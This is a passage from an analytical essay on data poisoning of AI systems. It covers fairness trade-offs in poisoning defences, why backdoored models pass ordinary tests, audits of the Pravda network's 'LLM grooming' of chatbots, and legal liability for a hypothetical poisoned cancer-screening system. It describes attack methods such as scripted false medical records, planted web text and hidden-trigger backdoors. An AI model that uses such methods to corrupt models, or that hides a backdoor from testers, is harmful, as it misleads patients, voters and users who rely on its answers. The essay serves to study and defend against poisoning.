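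Scores can also miss unfairness even when they are reported honestly. Suppose one bank has 100 deserving applicants, 99 advantaged and one disadvantaged, and approves them all. Another has one deserving advantaged applicant and 99 deserving disadvantaged ones, and refuses them all. Each bank treats its two groups alike, so each scores 0. Together, the banks approve 99% of deserving advantaged applicants and 1% of deserving disadvantaged ones.

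### Privacy rules that make attacks harder to find

Some attacks show up only when someone compares many people's records, which privacy law discourages. Abtahi and colleagues imagine an attacker who pays 200 to 500 people to visit doctors and report scripted symptoms, so that false records enter a hospital's training data. Each visit looks genuine, and only a comparison across patients could reveal the script.

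HIPAA, the US health privacy law, permits hospitals to search patient records for signs of an attack as part of hospital operations or research, under conditions that can include removing names or getting an ethics board's approval. Most hospitals still avoid large-scale searches of identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives medical data special protection and restricts automated decisions about people. A hospital may also need evidence of an attack to justify the search that would produce that evidence.

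Abtahi and colleagues concede that neither law forbids the analysis outright. Both allow hospitals to process data for their operations and for legitimate security purposes, so the obstacles are practical "rather than insurmountable legal barriers". A hospital would need a formal monitoring procedure and a documented reason for it. The researchers present this as their own reading of the law, not as legal advice.

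Relaxing the rules could also harm patients, some more than others. Abtahi and colleagues suggest that a group of records with unusually similar wording is one warning sign. Patients who share an interpreter might well produce such records, and so might people from one village who describe pain with the same idiom. A hospital that treated them as suspects could drive them away from care. The hospital could reduce this risk by removing names before the search and having a person review any match before anyone contacts a patient.

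### Vetted datasets and the people they leave out

A developer could avoid strangers' data by training only on a closed collection from trusted sources. This would stop an attacker who buys an expired web domain, but not an insider, so Abtahi and colleagues call it a misconception that in-house data is safe.

Vetting also favours people who have plenty of edited text in their language. Suppose one language has 10 billion words online, a fifth of them in newspapers, books and official documents. A developer who accepts only those sources keeps 2 billion words. Another language has 20 million words online, mostly in forums and personal pages, and only 2% come from edited sources. The developer keeps 400,000 words, about as many as in four novels, and the model will barely learn the language. The same can happen to a dialect of a large language if newspapers seldom print it.

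Smaller vetted sets have a similar problem. Some filters use 10 to 1,000 trusted examples as a model of clean data. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect these sets to contain too few minority examples, so the filter would still flag minority examples as poison. A random sample of 1,000 celebrity pictures would include about nine blond men. A balanced set might solve this, but the researchers note that it is hard to collect enough minority examples and be sure they are clean.

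### Poisoned data harms the same communities

One argument for these defences is that poisoning also harms minorities, often more than other people. An attacker who plants 200,000 words makes up 1% of the smaller language's text but only 0.002% of the larger one's. Attackers can also target a minority directly. Chan and Tong, whose own attack widened the gap between men and women, urge developers to monitor fairness for this reason. A community whose text isn't filtered may therefore end up with a model that an attacker has poisoned to work against it.

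Whether a minority gains from a defence depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose a bank's filter for poisoned data lowers accuracy for minority applicants by 2 percentage points but prevents an attack that would lower it by 20. Those applicants are better off with the filter if the chance of that attack is above 10%. Nobody has good estimates of that chance, but it need not be high for the filter to leave them better off than no defence at all.

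It does not show that the minority should bear the burden, because the bank could, for example, have someone review the 800 minority records before discarding any. At ten minutes each, this would take one person less than four weeks. The reviewer would miss some poisoned records but could keep many that are merely unusual.

The same is true of the small language. Reading all 20 million words at 200 words a minute would take about 1,700 hours, or one person's working year, while reading the larger language's 10 billion would take about 500 working years. A developer that can afford to train a large model can usually afford to pay a few speakers of the smaller language to check the text in that language, and they would probably be better than an automatic filter at telling normal text from abnormal text.

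## Whether users can still trust a system that may be poisoned

A tenant who asks a chatbot whether an eviction notice is valid cannot see the documents the chatbot was trained on. Its developer may have protected that data well, but she cannot check. If she acts on the answer, she relies on strangers to have kept false legal advice out of the data, including any that a landlords' lobby might have planted.

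### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Relying on something means acting on the expectation that it will work. The philosopher Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trust involves more than reliance, because someone we trust can betray us, while something we merely rely on can only disappoint us. One of her examples was Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in, they might have been late, but he would not have betrayed them, because he had never offered to keep time for anyone.

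People's trust often fails to match the trustworthiness of whoever or whatever they trust. They trust swindlers, for example, and distrust honest strangers. Onora O'Neill has argued that we should worry less about raising trust in general and more about helping people place it well. An advertising campaign that made people trust chatbots more would make a poisoned chatbot more dangerous without making any chatbot safer.

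Some philosophers hold that we can trust only people and institutions. Mark Ryan argued in a 2020 article that an AI system has no feelings towards the people who depend on it and cannot take responsibility for what it does, so people can rely on it but not trust it. On this view, the tenant relies on the chatbot, and any trust the tenant has is in the company behind it. C. Thi Nguyen disagrees. He describes trust as an attitude of not questioning something, which people can take towards objects too. A climber trusts her rope in this sense when she puts her whole weight on it without wondering whether it will hold.

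Nguyen's account describes the state of mind a poisoner exploits, because planted advice works best on people who have stopped checking. Ryan's account is more useful for working out who let the tenant down. She can't sensibly accuse the chatbot of betrayal, and she never trusted the poisoner. The company betrayed her if it promised careful checks and skipped them. If it did the checks and the poison got through anyway, the chatbot she relied on failed, but probably no one she trusted betrayed her.

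### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can argue that good test results give nobody a reason to trust that a model is free of poison:

1. Evidence warrants trust in a model's integrity only if it would probably look different had someone poisoned the model.
2. The results of ordinary tests would probably look the same.
3. So passing ordinary tests does not warrant trust in a model's integrity.

The second premise is false for indiscriminate poisoning but well supported for backdoors and narrowly targeted attacks, which ordinary tests seldom detect.

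Imagine 10,000 models, of which attackers have poisoned 100, or 1%. A buyer uses a test that 95% of clean models pass, and the poisoned ones do just as well. Then 9,405 clean models and 95 poisoned ones pass. If the buyer picks one of these 9,500, the chance that it is poisoned is still 1%. The general rule is

P(poisoned | pass) = P(poisoned) × P(pass | poisoned) / P(pass)

When clean and poisoned models pass a test equally often, P(pass | poisoned) equals P(pass). The two terms cancel in Bayes' rule, so passing doesn't change the probability that a model is poisoned. A buyer who thought a model had a 20% chance of being poisoned should still think so after it passes.

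The first premise is easier to attack. In an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske, a zoo visitor sees a striped animal in the zebra pen. It would look the same if it were a painted mule. Most people would still say she has good reason to believe it is a zebra, because zoos have little to gain from painting mules and would look ridiculous if anyone noticed.

A buyer has no good grounds for assuming that a model is clean because poisoning is rare. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how common it is, and a poisoner may have a lot to gain. This doesn't mean the buyer must distrust the model, but passing a benchmark adds nothing to whatever confidence the buyer already had, and that confidence has to rest on something else. Benchmark scores are therefore not evidence that nobody has tampered with a model.

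A small chance of poisoning need not stop the tenant from using the chatbot. If 1% of chatbots have a backdoor that spoils one answer in 1,000, poisoning spoils one answer in 100,000 on average. If ordinary errors spoil one legal answer in 20, they are 5,000 times more common. But if the attacker targeted questions about eviction, that average doesn't apply to her, and there is a 1% chance that her answer was planted to mislead people like her.

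### Evidence that can tell a clean model from a poisoned one

Passing a check supports trust in a model's integrity if poisoned models fail the check more often than clean ones. Suppose an independent auditor examines the inner workings of the 10,000 models and clears 98% of the clean ones but only 40% of the poisoned ones. Of the 9,742 models cleared, 40 are poisoned, so a model's chance of being poisoned falls from 1% to 0.4% once it is cleared. Of the 258 that fail, 60 are poisoned, or 23%. A model that fails is still probably clean, but that chance of poisoning is a good reason to investigate.

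Those percentages may not hold for a real attack, because an auditor can measure them only on backdoors built for testing, and an attacker may use a different kind. An audit also covers only one version of a model, which the developer may replace a few weeks later.

Provenance records can help too, because planted documents often come from different sources than genuine ones. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed websites under EU sanctions from its training data, including the Pravda network, a group of sites that republish Kremlin propaganda. They also filtered Russian-language text more strictly on some topics, on the grounds that Russian law suppresses opposing views. But knowing who published a document doesn't establish whether it is true. Someone who buys an expired domain inherits its reputation, and a false claim can spread to sites that aren't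 on any blocklist. The stricter filter will presumably also remove some honest writing by Russian speakers.

The tenant can check the answer herself by asking a chatbot from another company the same question. If each chatbot has a 1% chance of having learned planted advice about evictions, and those chances are independent, the chance that both have learned it is 1 in 10,000. They are unlikely to be independent, though, because developers collect text from many of the same web pages. If half the attacks that reach one chatbot also reach the other, the chance rises to 1 in 200. Disagreement between the two would be more informative than agreement, since it would at least give her a reason to look further.

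Another reply is that patients cannot test their doctors' knowledge either, but trust them because of medical schools, licensing boards and colleagues who would notice gross mistakes. These institutions meet the sceptic's standard, because an incompetent doctor is less likely than a competent one to hold a licence. Some institutions also deal with hidden influence. In the United States, drug companies must report their payments to doctors, so a patient can look up whether the maker of her pills has paid the doctor who prescribed them.

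This shows that people can reasonably trust someone they have not checked themselves. It supports trusting AI developers only to the extent that comparable institutions oversee them, and those institutions are new and have much less access. A failure could also affect far more people, since a popular chatbot could give the same planted advice to millions, while a doctor who takes bribes misleads his own patients.

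### The Pravda network

Outside auditors can also disagree, as they have over the Pravda network. Its roughly 150 websites published 3.6 million articles in 2024, by one estimate, but hardly anyone reads them. One English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded that the articles were probably written for machines, and called the tactic "LLM grooming" (an LLM is a large language model).

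NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* in March 2025. It audited ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The testers raised each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. One false claim was that Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social media platform, and six of the ten chatbots explained the supposed ban when the testers asked why he had imposed it.

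The 33.55% figure does not measure how likely a chatbot is to mislead an ordinary user, because a third of the requests came from the imaginary propagandist, some with instructions for getting round the chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a caveat. Only 56 answers linked to the network's false stories, so we cannot tell from the audit where most of the roughly 151 false answers came from.

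Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, offered a different explanation. A data void is a topic that reliable sources hardly cover, so searches for it return mostly unreliable ones. The researchers asked four chatbots 13 yes-or-no questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited the Pravda network, usually while disputing the claim or calling it unverified.

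All 34 citations appeared in answers to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The 96 answers to general questions, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, contained none. Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that successful grooming would have produced citations on all kinds of questions, and concluded that data voids were the better explanation.

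That inference is doubtful, because grooming would also show up mainly on obscure questions. Planted text should have most effect where there is little other text to outweigh it, as with the junk emails containing the word "invoice" in the made-up spam filter. A data void explains why a chatbot picks up a false story, but somebody still has to put the story there, possibly on purpose. The researchers acknowledge that a campaign could target data voids, but they think this one did not, because the network copies pro-Kremlin material wholesale, whether or not Western media cover the subject.

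In their figures, Google's Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but it never cited the Pravda network. Its errors may have come from other websites, training data or hallucination.

### Why the audits disagree

More audits followed in 2026. The American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to test six chatbots on recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). The think tank Demos tested five models on claims by a sanctioned Russian organisation, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). Greene and Shapiro describe a program that automatically generates questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine (*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, 2026). They attribute the alarming results of earlier audits mainly to the small number of questions those audits asked.

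GDI, a group that tracks online disinformation, took the opposite approach in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) and looked for the hardest questions. It asked two models only about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets had hardly covered.

| Audit | Answers | Subject of the questions | Share that repeated, supported or failed to debunk the claims |
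|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 450 | Pravda claims, with a third of requests seeking misinformation | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 416 | Kremlin claims, as yes-or-no questions | 5% |
| Demos, reported by InternetUA | 3,000 | Claims by one Russian organisation | About 17% |
| NPR | 180 | Recent claims by three states | About 25% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Nearly 90,000 | Kremlin propaganda and news about Ukraine | Under 10% |
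| GDI | 256 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% |

The auditors counted different things. NPR treated muddled answers as failures, while GDI counted any answer that repeated a claim, even if the answer went on to question it. The two models GDI tested, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, presented the claim as true in about 34% and 20% of their answers. Results also vary by chance. When Mistral was asked eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, its answers ranged from a flat yes to saying there was no evidence of it.

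Most of the variation in failure rates probably comes from the choice of questions. A user is unlikely to get Kremlin propaganda in reply to a general question about the war, but may well get it when asking about an obscure rumour. An overall failure rate is therefore a poor guide to a particular user's risk unless the questions tested resemble hers.

*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study of Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election for a NATO-accredited research centre, complicates the data-void explanation. It analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants, which cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of their answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. These sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, where there was no data void. Most were openly Russian state media and institutions, and the Pravda network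 supplied only 1% of the hostile citations.

The answers in Latvia were generally factual, so a citation of this kind does not prove an answer false. But the assistants rarely told readers that a source was state-owned. A Russian-speaking voter might therefore trust an article more than she would if she knew who published it, even if the article was accurate.

### Training data or live search?

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a false article can affect an answer either because the model learned from it during training or because the chatbot found it in a search. Only the first is data poisoning in the strict sense.

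Nearly all the direct evidence about the Pravda network concerns live search. One chatbot in NewsGuard's audit cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before the audit came out. Its developer could hardly have collected the article, trained a model on it and released that model in those two weeks. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also attribute the differences they found mainly to how assistants retrieve sources, partly because citations of hostile sources did not increase as the election approached.

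There is less evidence that the network has reached training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by DFRLab, a laboratory at the American think tank the Atlantic Council, searched the Common Crawl web archive. The archive held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release contains roughly 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in one release, they would make up about 0.002% of it.

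DFRLab tested whether Llama 3.1 405B had learned from such pages by giving it the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it could continue the text. The model reproduced a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories almost word for word. The same method failed with another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab could not test the Pravda network because most of the network's articles are newer than the model. Its statement that training data "has already been compromised" is therefore stronger than its evidence about Pravda.

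DFRLab also cites the finding that 250 documents can compromise a large model, but that finding was about a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. False claims about Ukraine, like those about vaccines, have to compete with accurate text. The 40,000 propaganda pages may therefore have less effect than the comparison suggests, except on subjects that other sites don't cover.

However, propaganda can affect a model through training. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) found that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in one public training collection, or 1.64%, matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. The researchers then further pretrained Llama 2, an older open model, on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable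 to the government than the original model's answers.

Commercial models showed a similar pattern. Nine people compared the models' answers to the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and English, and rated the Chinese answer as more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. This is consistent with training data being the cause but does not prove it, since Chinese and English texts about China differ in many ways. Messing, one of the researchers, later found that newer models complete memorised phrases from state media at substantially higher rates than the models in the original study.

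State newspapers presumably write for human readers, so their articles are not poisoned samples. The Pravda network is a stronger candidate for poisoning because it has so few readers, though its intent is still an inference. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow whose fabrications the network has spread, told a meeting there in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI", but that does not establish what the network's operators intended.

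An auditor could tell the two routes apart by asking a chatbot the same questions with its web access switched off. If it still repeated a story that had appeared only on the network's sites, training would be the likely cause. The auditor would need a model with training data recent enough to include the story, and some assurance from the developer that web search was actually off.

There is good evidence that chatbots sometimes retrieve Pravda articles and that the articles are available to developers, but so far no comparable evidence that any model has absorbed them. Blocking the sites may not be enough even for live search. When GDI excluded 191 sites from Claude's results, answers drawing on them fell from 30 out of 34 to one. But Claude agreed with the false claims about as often with the sites blocked as without (10 answers in one case and 13 in the other), and the test was too small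 to show a real difference.

### How people react to errors and warnings

People do not reliably match their trust in a system to its performance. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey ran five experiments in which people bet on forecasts by either a statistical model or a human. Those who had watched the model forecast, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human.

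This tendency would favour a well-made backdoor. Users would lose confidence in a clean model that makes frequent, visible mistakes but keep trusting a poisoned one that errs only after a trigger. The experiments involved forecasting models, though, and people may be more forgiving of a chatbot that explains itself fluently.

Many people rely on AI systems that they say they do not trust. Nicole Gillespie, Steven Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, and published the results in 2025. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems. Yet 66% of the employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes because of AI. News of poisoning could therefore make people more anxious without making them check AI output more carefully.

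General warnings about manipulation can also do harm. Alyukov and colleagues cite research showing that alarm about disinformation can make people more sceptical of credible content and more supportive of repressive policies. In one experiment they cite, published in 2019, Emily Van Duyn and Jessica Collier showed people tweets about fake news by politicians, journalists and other prominent figures. The readers then trusted the media less and were worse at recognising real news.

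None of these studies told people that someone had poisoned a model. An experiment that did would need at least two comparison groups, one told about an accidental fault of the same size and one told nothing, to show whether people were reacting to the sabotage or just to the errors. It should also measure whether people rejected more of the model's false answers in particular or more of its answers overall.

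### Calling an accurate answer poisoned

Suppose a chatbot correctly tells voters that court records show their mayor took bribes, and the mayor replies that his opponents poisoned the chatbot. His supporters cannot easily rule this out, because a poisoned model can look normal in every test they know of.

The sceptic's standard for reassuring test results also applies to the mayor's accusation. The mayor has a motive to make it whether or not it is true. If he would be just as likely to accuse a clean chatbot as a poisoned one, the accusation should not change anyone's estimate of how likely it is that the chatbot is poisoned.

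Such denials can work. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults for *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). Participants read about real political scandals, followed by made-up responses from the politicians. Politicians who falsely dismissed a written report as misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent. The tactic largely failed when there was video of the scandal. Chatbots normally answer in text, the format in which denials worked, although the experiments did not involve chatbots.

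Governments already use a related argument. Vladimir Putin complained in 2023 that Western generative models are selective and biased and sometimes ignore Russian culture. Dougan told the Moscow meeting that existing models favour the West because they were trained on Western media, and offered this as a reason to train AI "from the Russian perspective". Both encouraged listeners to reject an answer because of the model's training data, without asking whether the answer was true, though neither alleged data poisoning. The complaint about bias may have some merit, which would make it more useful to someone who wants to dismiss an accurate answer.

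An attacker can also damage trust by falsely claiming success. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to confuse researchers and justify their budgets. NewsGuard said its audit validated Dougan's promise of a new channel for propaganda. If the audit mostly measured the effects of live search and hostile prompts, NewsGuard overstated his success. Claiming to have poisoned a chatbot is far easier than poisoning one, and people who believe the claim may start to doubt answers that nobody has tampered with.

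Besides pointing to a suspicious answer, someone who makes an honest accusation can produce the planted documents and show when they appeared. They can also ask the developer whether the model trained on those documents and whether the answer changes in a version trained without them. Outsiders rarely have access to the records needed for these last two steps, so a developer that keeps its records secret makes it harder to prove true accusations and to refute false ones.

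Voters can often check the chatbot's answer without settling whether it was poisoned. If court records show that the mayor took bribes, it doesn't matter what the chatbot learned from. The tenant can look up the law the chatbot cites or take the notice to a housing adviser. Switching to an ordinary search engine might not protect her. When NPR compared the two, chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, but the AI summaries above those results left them unchallenged most often.

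## Who is responsible when a poisoned system does harm

A 64-year-old woman with a persistent cough has a chest scan at a hospital network like the one described earlier, whose poisoned AI system finds only half the cancers in women over 60. The system reports nothing wrong, and her doctor diagnoses bronchitis. Fourteen months later, another hospital finds a tumour that has spread. She wants to know who is to blame and who will pay for her care, and the answers may differ.

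### One missed tumour

In this made-up case, the company that built the system trained it on a free collection of 400,000 scans published by a university team. An unknown attacker used a stolen login to add 900 scans of older women with early cancers, all labelled as clear.

| | What they knew | What they could have done | What they gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | That cancers would go undiagnosed | Left the data alone | Unknown |
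| University team | That a radiologist had complained about wrong labels eight months before the company used the data | Checked the labels and warned users | Academic credit |
| Developer | That poisoning was possible, but not that it had happened | Tested the system by age and sex on scans from another source | $6 million a year in sales |
| Hospital network | The system's average accuracy | Asked for results by group, or had radiologists read some of the cleared scans | $400,000 a year in radiologists' time |
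| Doctor | That the patient had coughed for two months and lost weight | Asked a radiologist to look at the scan | A few minutes |

The attacker is most to blame, because only he meant to harm patients. Of the others, the developer had the best chance of preventing the harm. It knew the most about how such systems fail, could have run a test that would have revealed the poisoning, and earned enough to pay for it.

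A formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, in a case about a runaway barge, helps to show whether skipping the test was negligent. A precaution is worth taking if

B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the test costs $40,000, and a year of poisoning causes 40 missed cancers with losses of $500,000 each, or $20 million in all. The developer should then run the test if the probability is above one in 500. Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance of an attack, but the same test would also expose accidental failures, such as a shortage of older women in the data. The chance of one or the other is probably well above one in 500.

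The university team had less money and sold nothing, and nobody could reasonably expect it to check 400,000 labels by hand. Its fault was ignoring a specific complaint. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning Systems* (2019) lists a similar open legal question, whether those who host models for download have a duty to check them for tampering.

The hospital network could not have inspected the training data, but it relied on a single accuracy figure when it bought a system whose errors can kill patients. The doctor's responsibility depends on the patient's symptoms. Two months of coughing and weight loss were a reason to look further, regardless of the report. If the patient had had no symptoms, trusting the report would have been reasonable.

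Doctors can also get more than their share of the blame, partly because a patient knows her doctor and has probably never heard of the developer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The person nearest the machine takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

If the system scored loan applications, the loan officer would be in the same position as the doctor. The officer might have even less chance of noticing a mistake, because a wrongly refused applicant never gets the chance to repay. The bank, however, can compare approval rates between groups without waiting to see how any loan turns out.

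### Does the attacker's act excuse everyone else?

The developer might argue that the attacker alone caused the harm:

1. If a person freely and deliberately causes harm, an earlier careless act by someone else is not the cause of that harm.
2. The attacker freely and deliberately caused the missed cancers.
3. So the developer's carelessness did not cause them.

The first premise has respectable support in H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959), which describes the common view that a free, deliberate and informed act usually breaks the link between earlier conduct and the harm. If a shop carelessly sells a knife with a loose handle and the buyer stabs someone with it, few people would blame the shop for the stabbing.

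But the premise fails when the earlier fault was failing to guard against that kind of act. A pharmacist who leaves the morphine cupboard unlocked can't defend himself by saying that a thief took the morphine, because thieves are the reason for the lock. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of American law, likewise says that if the chance that someone will commit a crime is what makes a person's conduct negligent, the crime does not relieve that person of liability.

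Blaming the attacker fully does not reduce the developer's blame, because blame, unlike a bill for damages, is not a fixed sum to be divided between them.

However, a party is not always liable for harm it could have foreseen. In the English case *Perl v Camden* (1984), thieves entered the local council's poorly secured empty flat, broke through a wall and stole from the business next door. The Court of Appeal held that the council was not liable, even if it could have foreseen the burglary. People generally have no legal duty to protect their neighbours from criminals.

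The developer is in a different position because it sold the hospital a system for finding cancer and invited people to rely on it. The university team's position is closer to the council's. The team gave away data and promised little, so the main argument for holding it responsible is that it ignored the complaint.

When an attack is foreseeable, people are obliged to take reasonable precautions, but not to guarantee that they work. If the developer had tested the system separately for each group, checked where its data came from and still missed a well-hidden backdoor, it would not be to blame for the result.

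### When did poisoning become foreseeable?

Researchers have known about poisoning for about two decades, and Cinà (2022) reports in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* that it had become the most feared threat to machine learning systems. Researchers' awareness of the threat does not establish when a hospital manager should have known about it.

Companies that let the public teach their products had reason to worry by March 2016 at the latest, when Microsoft's admission about one product, Tay, put every other developer on notice. After withdrawing Tay, Microsoft said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack" (quoted in Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020, *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*).

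Developers who train on web data could reasonably be expected to foresee poisoning from 2023, when Carlini and colleagues showed how cheaply a stranger could control part of a large dataset. The Cyber Security CRC's *Poison the well* (2023), an Australian policy report, brought the warning to people outside the field and recommended closer oversight of training data. By 2024 the EU had named data poisoning in a law, so a large hospital or bank that buys AI systems can no longer call the danger unforeseeable, though an ordinary doctor still can unless the hospital has provided training on it.

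The law usually requires only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, so a developer could be liable even if it could not have foreseen a stolen university login. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in and suffered burns in an explosion. The House of Lords held their employer liable because burns were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. Similarly, the developer needed to foresee only that someone might tamper with data from outside contributors.

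### Many hands and the responsibility gap

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of saying who is responsible for a decision when many people contribute to it. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, describes the same difficulty in AI, which arises because a few organisations build the largest models and many others adapt them.

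Shared safeguards make it easy for each participant to excuse itself. Suppose the university, developer, hospital and doctor each have a check that catches 60% of poisoned systems, and the checks are independent. If all four do their checks, only 2.6% of poisoned systems get through. If one skips its check, 6.4% get through, so each can truthfully say that its own check changes the result by only about four percentage points. But if all four skip their checks for this reason, every poisoned system gets through.

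The remedy is to decide in advance who must do what. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does this within a single company. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the European Commission department DG CNECT, explains that developers must allocate four responsibilities for the most serious risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code does not divide work between a developer and a hospital, so they have to do that in their contract.

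Medical ethics has paid limited attention to the question of responsibility. In *Ethical Responsibility in Medical AI*, Martinho, Sobreiro and colleagues (2026) sorted 187 studies by main theme and found that 34% dealt with transparency and 16% with responsibility. They sorted by keywords in titles and abstracts, so the percentages are rough. Martinho and colleagues describe accountability as fragmented between programmers, institutions and doctors.

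In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can control and predict it, and that nobody can fully predict a machine that learns. He concluded that some harms fall into a "responsibility gap", where it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

Poisoning does not fit this description well, because someone intended the machine to fail. Abtahi and colleagues describe a scenario in which a supplier provides a poisoned medical model, and they consider it impossible to identify the culprit. If the attacker is never found, someone is still responsible for the harm, but the patient lacks the evidence to show who.

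Matthias also faces the general objection that even if developers can't predict what a model will do, they can predict that it will sometimes do something unexpected. They can therefore be held responsible for choosing to release it, just as a tiger's owner can be held responsible for taking it to a park.

Everyone in the chain might take reasonable care and an untraceable attacker might still succeed. Nobody who can be identified would then deserve blame. The philosopher John Danaher has warned of a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for harm done by a machine but can find no suitable culprit. They could end up punishing the doctor, even though the doctor took reasonable care. But the patient can be compensated without anyone being found at fault, if the law makes whoever sold the product pay.

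### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and systems that score people's creditworthiness. Article 15 requires these systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their behaviour. Technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control "data poisoning", the article's term for attacks that try to manipulate the training data.

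This duty does not bind anyone yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed it because technical standards and national supervision were running late. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, which fall under separate vehicle rules.

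The duty does not apply to systems put on the market before those dates unless their design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore use a credit model released in November 2027 for years without the duty ever applying. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed significantly.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15 and in the matching rule for general-purpose models. The wording of Article 15 itself also raises two doubts. "Where appropriate" leaves developers room to argue that a measure was unnecessary. The reference to unauthorised third parties may not cover an employee who poisons data she has permission to edit, although the more specific sentence about poisoning has no such restriction.

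The Act relies on regulators and fines for enforcement. A breach of Article 15 does not in itself entitle a patient to compensation, so she would have to claim it under other laws.

### Compensation under the EU's new product law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products, whether or not the manufacturers were careless. It expressly counts software as a product and covers products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces.

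Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, noted on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. A directive does not normally let one private party sue another until national law contains its rules, so patients in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on older law in the meantime.

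If the hospital's system is new enough to fall under the EU's product liability directive (Council of the EU, 2024), the patient has a good claim against the developer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. The attacker's involvement does not reduce the developer's liability, because the directive holds manufacturers liable even when a third party contributes to the damage. The recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, give the example of someone who exploits a security weakness. A poisoner creates the defect instead of exploiting one, but the patient still received an unsafe product.

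An injured patient would normally have to prove the defect and its link to her injury, which is hard for an outsider. If she makes a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose evidence. The court will presume a defect if the developer refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once Article 15 applies, a failure to guard against poisoning could therefore help patients win compensation.

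The developer's best defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the developer knew. In the woman's case the defence should fail, because a simple test by age and sex would have revealed the problem. The defence is more likely to succeed for a backdoor with a secret trigger, though no court has yet decided such a case under the directive. Countries may remove this defence for certain products.

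A hospital that substantially modifies a system, for example by fine-tuning it for a new purpose, can count as its manufacturer. The university team probably doesn't, because the recitals exclude mere information from the definition of a product. If several companies are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from any one of them, and the companies can settle their shares among themselves.

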